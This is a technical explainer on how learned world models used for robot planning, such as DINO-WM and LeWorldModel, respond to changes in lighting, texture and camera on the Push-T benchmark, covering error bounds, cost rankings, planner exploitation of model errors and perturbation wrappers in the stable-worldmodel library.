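# How learned world models used for planning cope with changes in lighting, texture and camera

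## World models, planning and the kinds of change they meet

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe if it takes a given sequence of actions. The prediction can be a series of future images or, more often, a compressed description of them. An agent can plan with such a model by running many candidate action sequences through it, comparing the predicted outcomes with a desired one, and executing the sequence whose outcome comes closest. Control engineers were already planning with predictive models in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly using equations or simulators built by hand. More recently, researchers have used neural networks to fit the model directly to raw data, as Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) recount in *stable-worldmodel*.

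A robot's raw data is usually video. Cameras are cheap, and a model can learn from pixels without anyone defining in advance what counts as an object. But video also records the colour of the table, the angle of the lamp and whatever is in the background, all of which can change while the task stays the same. How much such a change harms prediction and planning depends on how the system gets from image to action, so this section describes that process first.

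### The Push-T task

Push-T is a simulated benchmark in which a round pusher, which cannot grip, slides a T-shaped block across a flat canvas. Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced the task in their work on diffusion policies for robots. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) adapted it by giving the agent an image of the current scene and a *goal image* showing the desired one. The agent must move both the block and the pusher to their positions in the goal image, which are chosen to be reachable within 25 steps. The canvas also shows a fixed green T, which marked the target in earlier versions but is only a landmark in this one.

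Contact makes this simple-looking task demanding. A push near the end of the crossbar spins the block, one through its centre slides it, and one that misses by a few pixels does nothing. Zhou and colleagues trained their model on 18,500 trajectories, which they made by replaying expert demonstrations with varying amounts of noise.

### From image to action

The world models that matter here have two main parts. The *encoder* $E$ turns the image $o_t$ at time $t$ into a *latent state* $s_t$, which is a vector or a set of vectors. The *predictor* $P$ takes a latent state and an action $a_t$ and computes the latent state that should follow:

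$$s_t = E(o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t).$$

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compresses a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, into a vector of 192. The predictor then works without pixels, taking its own output as its next input for as many steps as the plan requires, so its errors accumulate. Most implementations also give it a few earlier latent states, because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. On Push-T, Zhou and colleagues raised the success rate (the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches the goal) from 76% to 92% by supplying three frames instead of one.

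The model learns from recorded trajectories. The predictor computes the next latent state, the encoder processes the image that actually came next, and training reduces the squared distance between the two results. If the encoder is also learning, the model can reach zero prediction error through *collapse*, a useless solution in which every image maps to the same vector. Several of the models below differ mainly in how they prevent collapse, and the method they use influences which image features the latent state keeps.

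To plan, the agent needs a measure of how good a predicted outcome is. It encodes the goal image $o_g$ with the same encoder, $s_g = E(o_g)$, and scores an action sequence of length $T$ by the *goal cost*

$$C = \lVert s_T - s_g \rVert^2,$$

where $s_T$ is the last latent state that the predictor computes. The formula contains no coordinates for the block and none for the pusher. It measures distance between two encodings, and if the encodings carry the colour of the canvas along with the position of the block, then colour counts towards the distance too.

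The planner then searches for the action sequence with the lowest cost. Most of the work discussed here uses the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which needs only the cost of each candidate, not gradients. With the Push-T settings used in both papers by Maes and colleagues, one cycle runs as follows.

1. The encoder processes the current image and the goal image.
2. The planner draws 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, which at the outset has mean zero and standard deviation one.
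3. The predictor rolls each sequence forward for five steps, and the planner computes the goal cost of the final latent state.
4. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest sequences, the *elites*, and refits the mean and spread of the Gaussian to them.
5. It repeats the drawing, scoring and refitting for 30 rounds and takes the final mean as its plan.
6. The agent executes the plan, takes a new image and starts the cycle again.

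One plan therefore requires 9,000 candidate sequences and 45,000 predictor steps. Each predictor step spans five simulator steps, so a plan reaches 25 simulator steps ahead.

In the outer loop, called *model predictive control* (MPC), the agent plans a short way ahead, executes some or all of the plan, and then plans again from a new observation. Replanning keeps prediction errors from growing without limit. When Zhou and colleagues executed a single CEM plan without replanning, their model succeeded in 86% of Push-T episodes and 74% of episodes in a two-room navigation task. With replanning, it succeeded in 90% and 96%. But replanning can correct only the errors that a new image reveals, and that image passes through the same encoder as the old one. In the Push-T tests in *stable-worldmodel*, by Maes and colleagues, the agent executes all 25 steps of its plan before replanning and the episode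 ends after 50, so it plans from only two observations.

CEM is not guaranteed to find the best action sequence, and the success rate depends a good deal on the planner as well as the model. With the same trained model, Zhou and colleagues succeeded on 28% of Push-T trials using gradient descent and 86% using CEM without replanning.

### What the tested models learn

DINO-WM, the model of Zhou and colleagues, trains only a predictor on top of a frozen encoder, DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on well over a hundred million images. For each image, the encoder produces a 14-by-14 grid of patch features with 384 numbers per patch. The grid is bulky, but it preserves where things are. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with DINOv2's single summary vector, Push-T success fell from 90% to 44%. Because the encoder is frozen, it cannot collapse during training. Zhou and colleagues argue that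 perception is a general skill that benefits from internet-scale data, and they conjecture that such features reduce the need for training data covering every situation in the task. The features might also reduce the need for data covering changes in light and colour, though nothing in the predictor's training enforces this.

PLDM, short for Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model, trains its encoder and predictor together. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* for recorded trajectories without reward labels. To prevent collapse, they add several terms to the prediction loss. Among other things, these terms encourage each latent dimension to vary across the training batch, discourage dimensions from duplicating one another, and train a small auxiliary network to recover the action from two successive latent states. They tested PLDM on navigation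 tasks, using a planner that averages candidates and gives much more weight to those with a smaller distance to the goal, summed over the whole horizon. Maes and colleagues later retrained PLDM and ran it with CEM to produce the Push-T results. In the *LeWorldModel* experiments, their search over loss weights set the action-recovery term to zero, so the name "PLDM" covers a family of closely related systems.

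LeWorldModel keeps the joint training but replaces the collection of extra loss terms with one. Maes and colleagues project the latent states onto 1,024 random directions and penalise each one-dimensional projection according to how far it departs from a Gaussian. This heavily penalises an encoder that gives the same output for every image. The whole model has about 15 million parameters, trains on a single GPU in a few hours, and plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. *stable-worldmodel* gives fast planning as a reason for concentrating its robustness sweeps on LeWorldModel and PLDM. Both models train their encoders only on frames from one environment, so if every training frame shows a white canvas, neither loss determines how the encoder represents a red one.

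TD-MPC2 learns an encoder, a latent predictor, a reward predictor, a value function that estimates the reward still to come, and a policy that suggests actions. Its planner searches for action sequences with high predicted reward and high value at the end, whereas the other three models search for a short distance to a goal image. This suits an agent that can practise and collect rewards, but it suits fixed recordings poorly. When Zhou and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 without any reward signal, it solved none of their navigation, reaching or Push-T episodes. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes and colleagues measured a 12% success rate on Push-T, against 92% for DINO-WM and 94% for LeWorldModel. They suspect that the planner proposes actions unlike any in the data, for which the predictor's predictions are misleading. A bug is an unlikely explanation, because their implementation did well when it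 could train online. Since the model already fails in 88% of ordinary episodes, testing it under visual changes can reveal little further decline.

Other systems are also called world models but use their predictions differently. Models of the Dreamer family learn latent states partly by reconstructing the image, predict rewards, and serve as a simulator in which a separate policy is trained. After training, the policy chooses actions directly, without search. Video generators predict pixels. They can produce convincing footage, but each prediction takes a lot of computation, and Zhou and colleagues found that a diffusion model conditioned on actions drifted away from the true scene over long predictions. A *world-action model* is a robot policy that predicts future images or features together with its actions, whereas a *vision-language-action model* maps images and an instruction directly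 to actions without having to make that forecast. An unfamiliar image can impair all of these systems, but through mechanisms other than the goal cost.

### Appearance, states and physics

*Distribution shift* is the general term for any difference between the data on which a model trained and the data it meets in use. For present purposes it is too general. Let $x_t$ stand for the physical state of the scene, meaning the positions and velocities of everything in it. The dynamics $f$ determine what an action does, and a rendering process $R$ produces the image:

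$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t), \qquad o_t = R(x_t, v).$$

Here $v$ stands for everything that affects only the picture. A shift in appearance changes $v$. A shift in behaviour changes which states $x$ the agent starts from, passes through or has to reach. A shift in physics changes $f$. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes et al.) makes much the same distinction between visual, behavioural and physical regimes.

Behavioural shift arises easily on Push-T. Expert demonstrations show the block on its way to a target, while a pusher that moves at random leaves it in corners and at angles that experts seldom produce. When starts and goals come from such random trajectories, success drops considerably even if the colours are unchanged. A physical shift may be invisible. If the friction between block and canvas increases, the first image of the episode looks the same and the encoder represents it correctly, but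 the predictor then forecasts a slide that is too long.

Strictly speaking, a *visual perturbation* changes only how the scene looks, leaving its dynamics and the task the same. A simple check is to replay a sequence of actions that solved the task before the change, starting from the same state and without using observations. If the change was purely visual, the sequence still works.

Maes and colleagues demonstrate the contrast on a small scale in *LeWorldModel*. In three simulated environments, they either abruptly changed an object's colour mid-trajectory or teleported objects to random places, then measured the gap between the predicted and observed outcomes. Teleportation widened the gap significantly in every environment. The colour change widened it less, and not significantly. This is some evidence that the model's predictions depend more on where things are than on what colour they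 are. The experiment involved no planning, so it doesn't show that plans survive a change of colour, and the same group's later planning tests are much less reassuring.

Changes in lighting and background usually pass the replay check, because neither a shadow nor a blue canvas exerts a force on a T-shaped block. One exception is a canvas that takes on exactly the colour of the block. The physics is unchanged, but the image no longer contains the information the task requires, so no encoder could recover it from that frame. The other exception is when part of the background belongs to the task. In Zhou and colleagues' version of Push-T, recolouring or shifting the green T does not alter the goal, but in the earlier version the green T was the goal, so shifting it sets a new task.

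Object size fails the check because it also affects how the object moves. The pusher touches a larger T earlier and at a different distance from its centre, so the same push turns it through a different angle. The larger T may also be heavier. At the same density and thickness, a flat block scaled up by a fifth in both directions has 44% more mass. The literature is not always careful about this distinction. *stable-worldmodel* introduces a set of Push-T results as "targeted visual perturbations", but the table lists the size and shape of the pusher and block alongside their colours, and only the colour results concern appearance alone. Elsewhere the paper sorts such factors into visual, geometric and physical, which is the better classification.

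A camera move falls between a visual change and a change in dynamics. Rotating the camera above the Push-T canvas by a quarter turn changes no forces, and the old action sequence, replayed blindly, still brings the block to its target. By that criterion the change is visual. But an action that used to move the pusher to the right of the picture now moves it towards the top or the bottom, and the predictor learned the old relation between actions and movement in the picture. If the canvas were only recoloured, an encoder that discarded colour would give the predictor the same latent states as before, and planning would be unaffected. After a rotation, the encoder would have to recover a description of the scene that does not depend on the viewpoint, or the predictor would have to learn new transitions. If the goal image dates from before the camera moved, the goal cost also compares two different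 views of the canvas, and some distance can remain even when the block and pusher are exactly where they should be.

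## How a changed image leads to a wrong action

When the canvas in Push-T changes from white to red, the encoder, predictor and planner run as before, and none of them checks whether the image resembles the training data. The plan may still be right, because an error in the latent state can shrink, cancel out or lie in a direction that does not affect the choice of action.

### From the encoder to the cost

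Let $o$ be the image that the camera would have taken before the change, and $\tilde o$ the image it takes now of the same physical scene. The encoding error is

$$e = E(\tilde o) - E(o).$$

How far this error carries into the prediction depends on how strongly the predictor responds to its input. A function has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if it never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of $L$. If the predictor has this constant for every action, then the same $H$ actions, rolled forward from the right and the wrong starting state, lead to predictions that satisfy

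$$\lVert \tilde s_H - s_H \rVert \le L^H \lVert e \rVert .$$

Each predictor step multiplies the gap by at most $L$. Over the five steps of the Push-T settings, the gap can grow up to 32-fold if $L = 2$ and about 2.5-fold if $L = 1.2$, but it shrinks to about a third or less if $L = 0.8$.

The predictor also makes mistakes of its own, even from a perfect encoding. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) sets out the standard argument: if each step adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the gap $g_k$ between the predicted and the correct latent state after $k$ steps obeys $g_{k+1} \le L g_k + \epsilon$. That paper starts from $g_0 = 0$. With a changed image the gap starts at $\lVert e \rVert$ instead, and unrolling the inequality gives

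$$g_H \le L^H \lVert e \rVert + \epsilon \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} L^i .$$

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derived an earlier bound of this kind. The sum grows linearly with $H$ when $L = 1$ and exponentially when $L > 1$. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that $L > 1$ is normal for manipulation with a lot of contact. In Push-T, for example, shifting the pusher by a few pixels can turn a push into a miss, which leaves the block in quite a different place.

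A new background can increase both terms. It creates $e$, and it may also move the latent state into a region the predictor wasn't trained on, where the $\epsilon$ measured on ordinary images no longer applies.

As a forecast, though, $L^H \lVert e \rVert$ is very loose. It assumes that at every step the error occurs at the most sensitive state and points in the most sensitive direction. In practice, the predictor may damp an error in the direction it actually points, and successive errors may cancel. The bound is also the wrong measure for planning, because it limits how far a predicted outcome moves, while the planner only compares outcomes with one another.

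To see what the comparison depends on, suppose that the changed image displaces every candidate's predicted end state by the same vector $d$, and displaces the encoded goal by $d_g$, which is zero if the goal image dates from before the change. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the undisturbed end states of two action sequences $A$ and $B$. Writing $\tilde C$ for the goal cost after the change and expanding the squares gives

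$$\tilde C(A) - \tilde C(B) = C(A) - C(B) + 2\,(s_A - s_B)\cdot(d - d_g).$$

The term $\lVert d - d_g \rVert^2$ may be very large, but it appears in both costs and cancels when they are compared. Only the part of the displacement along the direction in which the two outcomes differ affects their ranking. Even a tiny displacement in that direction can reverse the order of two candidates whose costs were close, while a perpendicular displacement of any size has no effect on the order.

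CEM uses the costs only to choose the elites, so given the same random draws, it returns the same plan unless a different set of 30 candidates has the lowest costs. Other planners are slightly more sensitive. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), for example, averages the candidates with weights that fall exponentially with cost. These weights depend only on how far each candidate's cost is above the lowest, so an equal rise in every cost also leaves MPPI's plan unchanged, but increasing the differences between costs alters the plan even if the ranking stays the same.

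According to *Beyond a single latent space* (2026), two candidates with different errors keep their order if the sizes of the errors in their costs add up to less than the gap between the costs. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since two large errors of the same sign and size also preserve the order.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a robot moves along a line. Its latent state consists of a position $p$ and a background value $b$, and an action $a$ adds $a$ to $p$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. The robot starts at $(0, 0)$, the encoded goal is $(1, 0)$, and the planner looks one action ahead. The squared distance from the predicted state to the goal is $(a - 1)^2$, so the planner chooses $a = 1$.

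Someone now hangs new wallpaper behind the robot, and the encoder outputs $b = 3$. The goal image still shows the old wall. Every action leads to a predicted state $(a, 3)$, at a cost of

$$(a - 1)^2 + 9.$$

All the costs have risen by 9, but $a = 1$ is still the best action, even though the latent state has moved three times as far as the robot has to travel. The extra 9 would matter only to software that uses the cost itself, such as a rule that ends the episode once the cost falls below some threshold. That rule might never trigger, because the cost would be at least 9 even at the goal.

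Suppose the wallpaper also shifts the encoder's estimate of the position by 0.4. This shift is much smaller, but it lies along the line on which the candidates differ. The start becomes $(0.4, 3)$, the cost becomes $(a - 0.6)^2 + 9$, and the planner chooses $a = 0.6$. The robot moves to 0.6, where the encoder outputs 1.0. Replanning from there yields $a = 0$, so the robot stays 0.4 short of the goal permanently. Neither a larger search nor a better predictor would help, because everything after the encoder is working correctly.

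A new goal image does help. If someone photographs the goal in front of the new wallpaper, the encoder turns the picture into $(1.4, 3)$, and the cost is

$$(0.4 + a - 1.4)^2 + (3 - 3)^2 = (a - 1)^2,$$

which restores the right plan. In the notation above, $d$ and $d_g$ are now equal. If the offset varied a little with position, the first plan would miss slightly, but replanning would close the gap, because at the goal the current image and the goal image show the same thing.

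The wallpaper can also disturb the predictor. During training $b$ was always 0, so the data never settled what the predictor should do at $b = 3$. Suppose that it reads the position correctly but predicts that an action moves the robot by only $ka$, when the robot really moves by $a$. If the remaining distance is $r$, the planner looks for an action with $ka = r$ and chooses $a = r/k$. After the robot has moved, the remaining distance is

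$$r - \frac{r}{k} = -\frac{1-k}{k}\, r .$$

At $k = 0.8$ the factor is $-\tfrac14$. The robot overshoots to 1.25, then comes back to 0.9375, and each new plan cuts the remaining error to a quarter. At $k = 0.5$ the factor is $-1$, and the robot alternates between 2 and 0 indefinitely. Below 0.5 each jump is longer than the last. A fresh goal image makes no difference, because the encoder already represented both positions correctly. Replanning could not reduce the offset of 0.4, but it quickly reduces the position error caused by a moderate error in the predictor. With two plans per episode, as in the Push-T tests by Maes and colleagues, a predictor with $k = 0.8$ would leave one sixteenth of the original distance.

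### Rankings in trained models

A trained model has hundreds of latent dimensions, none of them labelled "background", but its prediction error can still be split into a part that all candidate action sequences share and a part specific to each candidate. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) makes this split for four families of models on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 candidates from each start. The shared part made up most of the mean squared error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of these 14, correcting only the candidate-specific part gave a better ranking, and a better top 30, than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error. The corrections used the true outcomes, so they can diagnose the problem, but a robot could not use them to plan. The shared part can also be harmful, as the offset of 0.4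 showed.

The same paper finds the source of some of the ranking errors by bypassing the predictor. It executes each candidate in the simulator, encodes the resulting image, and computes the cost from that encoding. It then measures Spearman's rank correlation between latent cost and physical outcome, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On Reacher, a task with a jointed arm, bypassing the predictor raised LeWorldModel's correlation from 0.464 to 0.975, so nearly all the misranking came from the predictor. On Push-T, the correlation rose from 0.193 to only 0.631. Distance between encodings was therefore a mediocre guide to distance between physical states on that task, even with perfect prediction and the ordinary white canvas.

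Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, reached a similar result for two models that use DINOv2 features, DINO-WM and the later JEPA-WM, which has a different predictor. They executed the planner's candidates and computed a normalised regret, which is 0 if the lowest-cost candidate is always the best one and 1 if it is no better than a random pick. For JEPA-WM on Push-T, regret was 0.31 among the candidates of the first CEM round and 0.58 among those of the last. By the last round, the search has discarded the candidates with high predicted cost, and those that remain resemble one another. Bypassing the predictor reduced regret only from 0.58 to 0.53 on Push-T, but from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze, a navigation task.

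Reordering the last candidates may not matter, even though a slight visual error could easily do it because the gaps in cost between them are small. With the full search of 30 rounds and 300 candidates, Zhang and Li found that JEPA-WM's top-ranked final candidate solved 66.7% of Push-T episodes, the same share as a randomly chosen one. With a small search of five rounds and 64 candidates, the top-ranked candidate succeeded in 18.1% of episodes and a random one in 1.8%. The ranking matters most before the search has narrowed to one region. A visual error that reorders only the last few candidates should therefore do little damage, but one that moves the lowest point of the cost, as the wallpaper moved it from 1 to 0.6, moves the whole search to the new point.

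### How planners exploit a model's errors

The planner passes on errors that come from outside, and it also tends to make errors worse. It picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, which is the true cost plus an error. Some candidates have a low predicted cost because they are good, others because the model underestimates their cost. If 300 candidates were equally good and the errors in their predicted costs were independent draws from a normal distribution, the chosen candidate's cost would be underestimated by nearly three standard deviations on average. This happens even if the model is unbiased, because the planner selects for low predicted cost.

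TD-MPC2 may be an extreme case. Its success rate on Push-T was 12% even without any visual change, and Maes and colleagues measured only 4% on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. To show what goes wrong, they projected the latent states of the expert demonstrations onto two dimensions and plotted trajectories on top. The expert's trajectories stayed within the cloud of training states, but those of TD-MPC2's learned policy soon left it. Outside the cloud, no data constrain the predictor, the reward estimate or the value estimate, so any of them may be far too optimistic.

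When TD-MPC2 trains online, the agent carries out the actions it has overestimated, observes the poor results and adds them to the training data, which would explain why it performs well in that setting. In offline training, nothing corrects these overestimates. However, a two-dimensional projection of the policy's trajectories can't establish why the plans failed, because it only shows where the trajectories went.

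Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured the effect more directly. A gradient-based planner starts from one action sequence and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction lowers the predicted cost. The model, however, trained only to predict the next state for actions in the data, and nothing in that objective makes its gradients a reliable guide to better actions. They defined the *model-simulator gap* as

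$$\Delta = \lVert E(o_{\text{final}}) - s_g \rVert^2 - \lVert s_T - s_g \rVert^2,$$

the goal cost of the state that the simulator really reaches minus the cost that the model predicted. On 50 unseen PointMaze trajectories, gradient descent steadily lowered the predicted cost while the real cost hardly improved, so the gap grew as planning went on. CEM showed practically no gap.

There are two hypotheses about the cause. Gradient descent may move smoothly into latent states that the model never encountered in training, or the cost surface may be so rough that the planner gets stuck in poor local minima. Each suggests a different remedy, and both were tested on DINO-WM. *Online World Modeling* supplies the missing data by running the planner's own action sequences in the simulator and training the model on the true outcomes. *Adversarial World Modeling* smooths the cost surface and needs no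 simulator. It perturbs the recorded actions and latent states in the direction that most increases the prediction error, then trains the model to predict the right outcome anyway. The table gives the success rates with replanning.

| Planner and model | PointMaze | Wall | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, original model | 68% | 80% | 76% |
| Gradient descent, online training | 88% | 80% | 76% |
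| Gradient descent, adversarial training | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| CEM | 92% | 82% | 92% |

Extra data from the planner's own excursions helped on only one of the three tasks and did not reduce the gap between model and simulator. Adversarial training helped on all three and did reduce the gap. This favours the second hypothesis, although the two methods differ in more than one respect. It also suggests that gathering more data may not stop a gradient-based planner from exploiting the model. Because adversarial training perturbs latent states as well as actions, it might also make the predictor more tolerant of encoding errors from a changed image. But it uses small worst-case perturbations around familiar states, whereas a red canvas causes a large, consistent shift, which the experiments did not test.

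CEM looks safe in this comparison, partly because PointMaze is an easy case for it. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested the current plan after every CEM round instead of only at the end. On PointMaze with DINO-WM, it also found no sign of exploitation. Whenever some round produced a successful plan, the final plan also succeeded. On Wall, a task in which the agent must pass through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, because the planner replaced good plans with worse ones that the model scored more favourably.

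Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 0% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. For Push-T, the figure was 0% with DINO-WM, 6% with JEPA-WM and 8% with LeWorldModel. CEM therefore seldom exploits these models on Push-T under normal conditions, so ordinary exploitation is less likely to explain a steep drop in success after the canvas changes colour.

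The cases that do occur are hard to screen out. Clipping every action to the range of the training data reduced the losses on Wall from 52% to 37% but left them at 16% on a cube task, where the planner combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. On Wall, the predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones about as well as chance. Tian and colleagues raised final success on Wall from 39% to 76% by adding a small network that infers the actions from the predicted states and penalises plans whose actions differ from the inferred ones. Some of the trouble on that task, however, came from faulty training data in which the recorded positions did not match the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected positions reached 82%.

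All of these experiments used the tasks' normal images. A visual change could make exploitation more common, because it starts the rollout in a less familiar part of the latent space, where the predictor's errors are probably larger and vary more between candidates. Choosing the lowest predicted cost is most misleading when errors are large and uneven.

### Why predictive training can favour the background

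The size of the encoding error depends on what the encoder has learned to keep. PLDM and LeWorldModel are *joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs), which learn by predicting the encoding of the next image rather than the image itself. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) showed that an encoder trained this way can keep the background, even though the background has nothing to do with the actions.

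The argument uses a deliberately useless solution. Suppose each recording has its own pattern of background noise, which is the same in every frame. The encoder copies some of the noise values into the latent state, and the predictor ignores the action and returns its input unchanged. The next latent state then equals the present one, so the prediction error is zero. The terms meant to prevent collapse are also zero. The noise differs between recordings, so every latent dimension varies across the batch, and the noise values are independent, so no dimension duplicates another. The model therefore achieves a perfect loss without representing any moving objects. In principle, this solution also satisfies LeWorldModel's penalty, because latent states copied from Gaussian noise already have the Gaussian distribution that the penalty favors.

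To test whether training arrives at such solutions, Sobal and colleagues made a million short sequences of a dot moving in a square. Each sequence had 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels, and each action specified the dot's next displacement. They added a background of random noise or photographs, which changed with every frame in some datasets and stayed fixed within a sequence in others. After training, they froze the model and fitted a single linear layer to recover the dot's position from its latent states. The JEPA models located the dot well when the background changed but failed when it was fixed, even after a separate search over 100 hyperparameter settings for each type and brightness of noise. A model that learned by reconstructing the image coped with fixed backgrounds up to one and a half times as bright as the dot.

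A second experiment used three dots in separate colour channels. The actions controlled one dot, another moved at random, and the third stayed still. In a square with sides of length 1, the JEPA trained with variance and covariance terms located the stationary dot with a root mean squared error of 0.066, but the error for the controlled dot was 0.277. An untrained network with random weights did better on the controlled dot, with an error of 0.235. A third type of model, which learned to infer the action from two successive encodings, showed the reverse pattern, with errors of 0.035 for the controlled dot and 0.272 for the stationary one. Such a large error for the stationary dot would be a drawback when a plan depends on a stationary object, such as a wall.

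The paper acknowledges that it uses toy images and small networks. Its result is also specific to datasets whose background is constant within each recording but differs between recordings. In Push-T with a white canvas throughout, the canvas colour never varies, so representing it cannot satisfy a penalty that requires variation, and the shortcut gives the encoder no reason to do so. The shortcut becomes available when each training episode has a different canvas colour. The simulator settings in *stable-worldmodel* produce such data because they sample a colour at the start of each episode and keep it until the end. More varied training images could therefore make a JEPA represent the background more strongly, unless something else in the training discourages it.

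In *Predictive Closure*, Levy (2026) argues that whether an encoder keeps a feature depends on how the feature relates to others, as well as on how predictable it is. A traffic light is hard to predict, but its colour helps to predict whether the cars will stop, so a predictive model benefits from encoding it. In controlled experiments, Levy found that models could represent unpredictable features better when those features helped to predict others. The noise in the dot experiment was unrelated to the dot's movement, but the background in real recordings may carry useful information. For example, when shadows move with the robot's arm, keeping part of the background can improve the model's predictions.

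Some evidence suggests that the problem affects the planner. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) compared latent cost with real cost for 64 action sequences in each of 30 scenes. With a plain LeWorldModel, the rank correlation was −0.02, so the planner could not use latent cost to tell which actions were better. Adding a loss that requires the model to recover the actions raised the correlation to 0.84. The gain came from the encoder, since applying the loss to the encoder alone gave 0.88, while applying it to the predictor alone gave 0.03. On a harder version of the task, where the same number of actions barely moved the object, the full model reached only 0.12.

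DINO-WM's encoder is frozen, so it cannot learn the shortcut while the world model trains, but its features may still contain a good deal of background. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) examined DINOv2 and two other pretrained encoders on a PointMaze image. In all three, the direction of greatest variation among the features mainly captured background and layout. The paper also shows DINO-WM failing a navigation run after the background changed, and proposes removing such features with an additional encoder based on *bisimulation*, which groups states by how they evolve. Background in the features does not by itself explain the failed run, because a shift that is the same for all candidates and perpendicular to the differences between them would not change their ranking. The failure may equally come from the predictor, which had never trained on latent states that contained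 the new background.

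## Test tools: simulator settings and image wrappers

A single failed run, such as DINO-WM's on the altered navigation background, could have several explanations. To choose between them, an experimenter has to change one property of the image, keep everything else the same, and repeat the test many times. The experimenter can make the change in the simulator, before it renders the image, or in a wrapper that alters the image before it reaches the agent.

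In the notation of the first section, the camera image is $o = R(x, v)$, where $x$ is the physical state and $v$ is everything that affects only the picture. A simulator setting replaces $v$ with some other value $v'$ and renders the scene again. A *wrapper* is a piece of code between the environment and the agent. It leaves the rendering alone and applies a function $W$ to the finished image:

$$\tilde o_{\text{setting}} = R(x, v'), \qquad \tilde o_{\text{wrapper}} = W(R(x, v)).$$

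The renderer has the positions of the lamp, the camera and every object, whereas the image wrapper $W$ receives only pixels. Most of the strengths and weaknesses of the two methods follow from this difference.

Maes and colleagues built simulator settings and image wrappers into stable-worldmodel, their open-source platform, and a single test can combine them. The platform uses Gymnasium, the standard Python interface for simulated environments. Its central object, the `World`, runs several copies of an environment at once. A `Policy` supplies the actions, and a `Solver` such as CEM searches for a plan. The `World` also records training data, so a perturbation intended for testing can also be included in the training set.

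### Factors of variation

Each environment that the library supports natively has a *variation space*, a list of the properties, or *factors of variation*, that a tester can change. The factors are grouped by parts of the scene. Push-T, for example, has groups for the agent (the pusher), the block, the goal and the background, so `agent.color` is the pusher's colour and `agent` alone covers all of the pusher's properties. Environments that run on the physics engine MuJoCo have groups for bodies, joints, cameras and physical parameters, with names such as `physics.floor.friction`. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reports between 6 and 17 factors for each of the 16 environments the library had at the time.

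The shorthand names are risky in a test of appearance because they can change more than appearance. Setting the variation to `agent` changes the pusher's size and shape as well as its colour, and setting it to `all` changes every native factor, including any physical ones. The example script in the paper by Maes and colleagues also varies the pusher's size and the canvas colour together. If success fell in that test, the cause could be the unfamiliar colour or the altered contact between pusher and block. To test appearance alone, the experimenter has to list the colour factors one by one.

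The library can draw a factor's value at random, or the tester can fix it. Either way, the value holds for the whole episode. Maes and colleagues chose this so that a tester can attribute a failure to a lasting change in the environment instead of noise on individual frames. With random draws, the success rate is an average over many colours, so a rate of 50% might mean that every canvas colour lowers success moderately, or that half the colours have no effect and the other half make every episode fail. A tester can distinguish these cases by running the same episodes with each colour fixed in turn.

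A factor can also have a constraint, and the library rejects any draw that violates it and tries again. An environment designer could use this to exclude canvas colours close to the block's colour, since a failure with a nearly invisible block would not be evidence about the model.

Simulator settings require access to the simulator. Atari games run from closed program files, and the survival game Craftax lets outside code read its images but not control how they are drawn, so neither has any native factors. A simulator can also vary only what it models. Push-T is a flat drawing with no light sources, and Maes and colleagues test it by varying colour, size, shape, angle, position and velocity. Testing a change of light requires a three-dimensional environment, such as the task in which a robot arm moves cubes. stable-worldmodel's *stable_worldmodel.envs package* page lists lighting, camera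 angle, and object colours and sizes as factors for that task.

### The eleven image wrappers

The stable-worldmodel library has eleven visual wrappers, which rewrite each frame after the environment renders it and before the model receives it. They therefore work on an Atari game as well as on Push-T. The table gives their effects, default settings and timing according to the library's documentation page *Custom environment wrappers*.

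| Wrapper | Effect on the frame | Default setting | When the effect changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ChromaKeyWrapper` | Replaces pixels of a chosen colour with a picture or video | Exact colour match only | A video advances at every rendering |
| `NoiseWrapper` | Adds Gaussian noise to the pixels | Standard deviation 10 | Every frame |
| `BlurWrapper` | Applies a Gaussian blur | Kernel of 5 pixels | Never |
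| `ColorJitterWrapper` | Alters brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | 0.2 for the first three, 0.05 for hue | Every episode |
| `GrayscaleWrapper` | Removes colour | Keeps three identical channels | Never |
| `RandomShiftWrapper` | Moves the whole frame and fills the gap with copies of the edge pixels | Up to 4 pixels | Every frame |
| `CutoutWrapper` | Masks random rectangles | One black rectangle, 10–20% of frame size | Every frame |
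| `OcclusionWrapper` | Covers the frame with solid rectangles | One black rectangle, 10–30% of frame size | Every episode |
| `MovingPatchWrapper` | Adds rectangles that drift and bounce off the edges | One white rectangle, 2 pixels per step | Every step, along a smooth path |
| `RandomConvWrapper` | Passes the image through a small filter with random weights | 3-by-3 filter | Every episode |
| `ResolutionWrapper` | Shrinks the frame and enlarges it again | Half size | Never |

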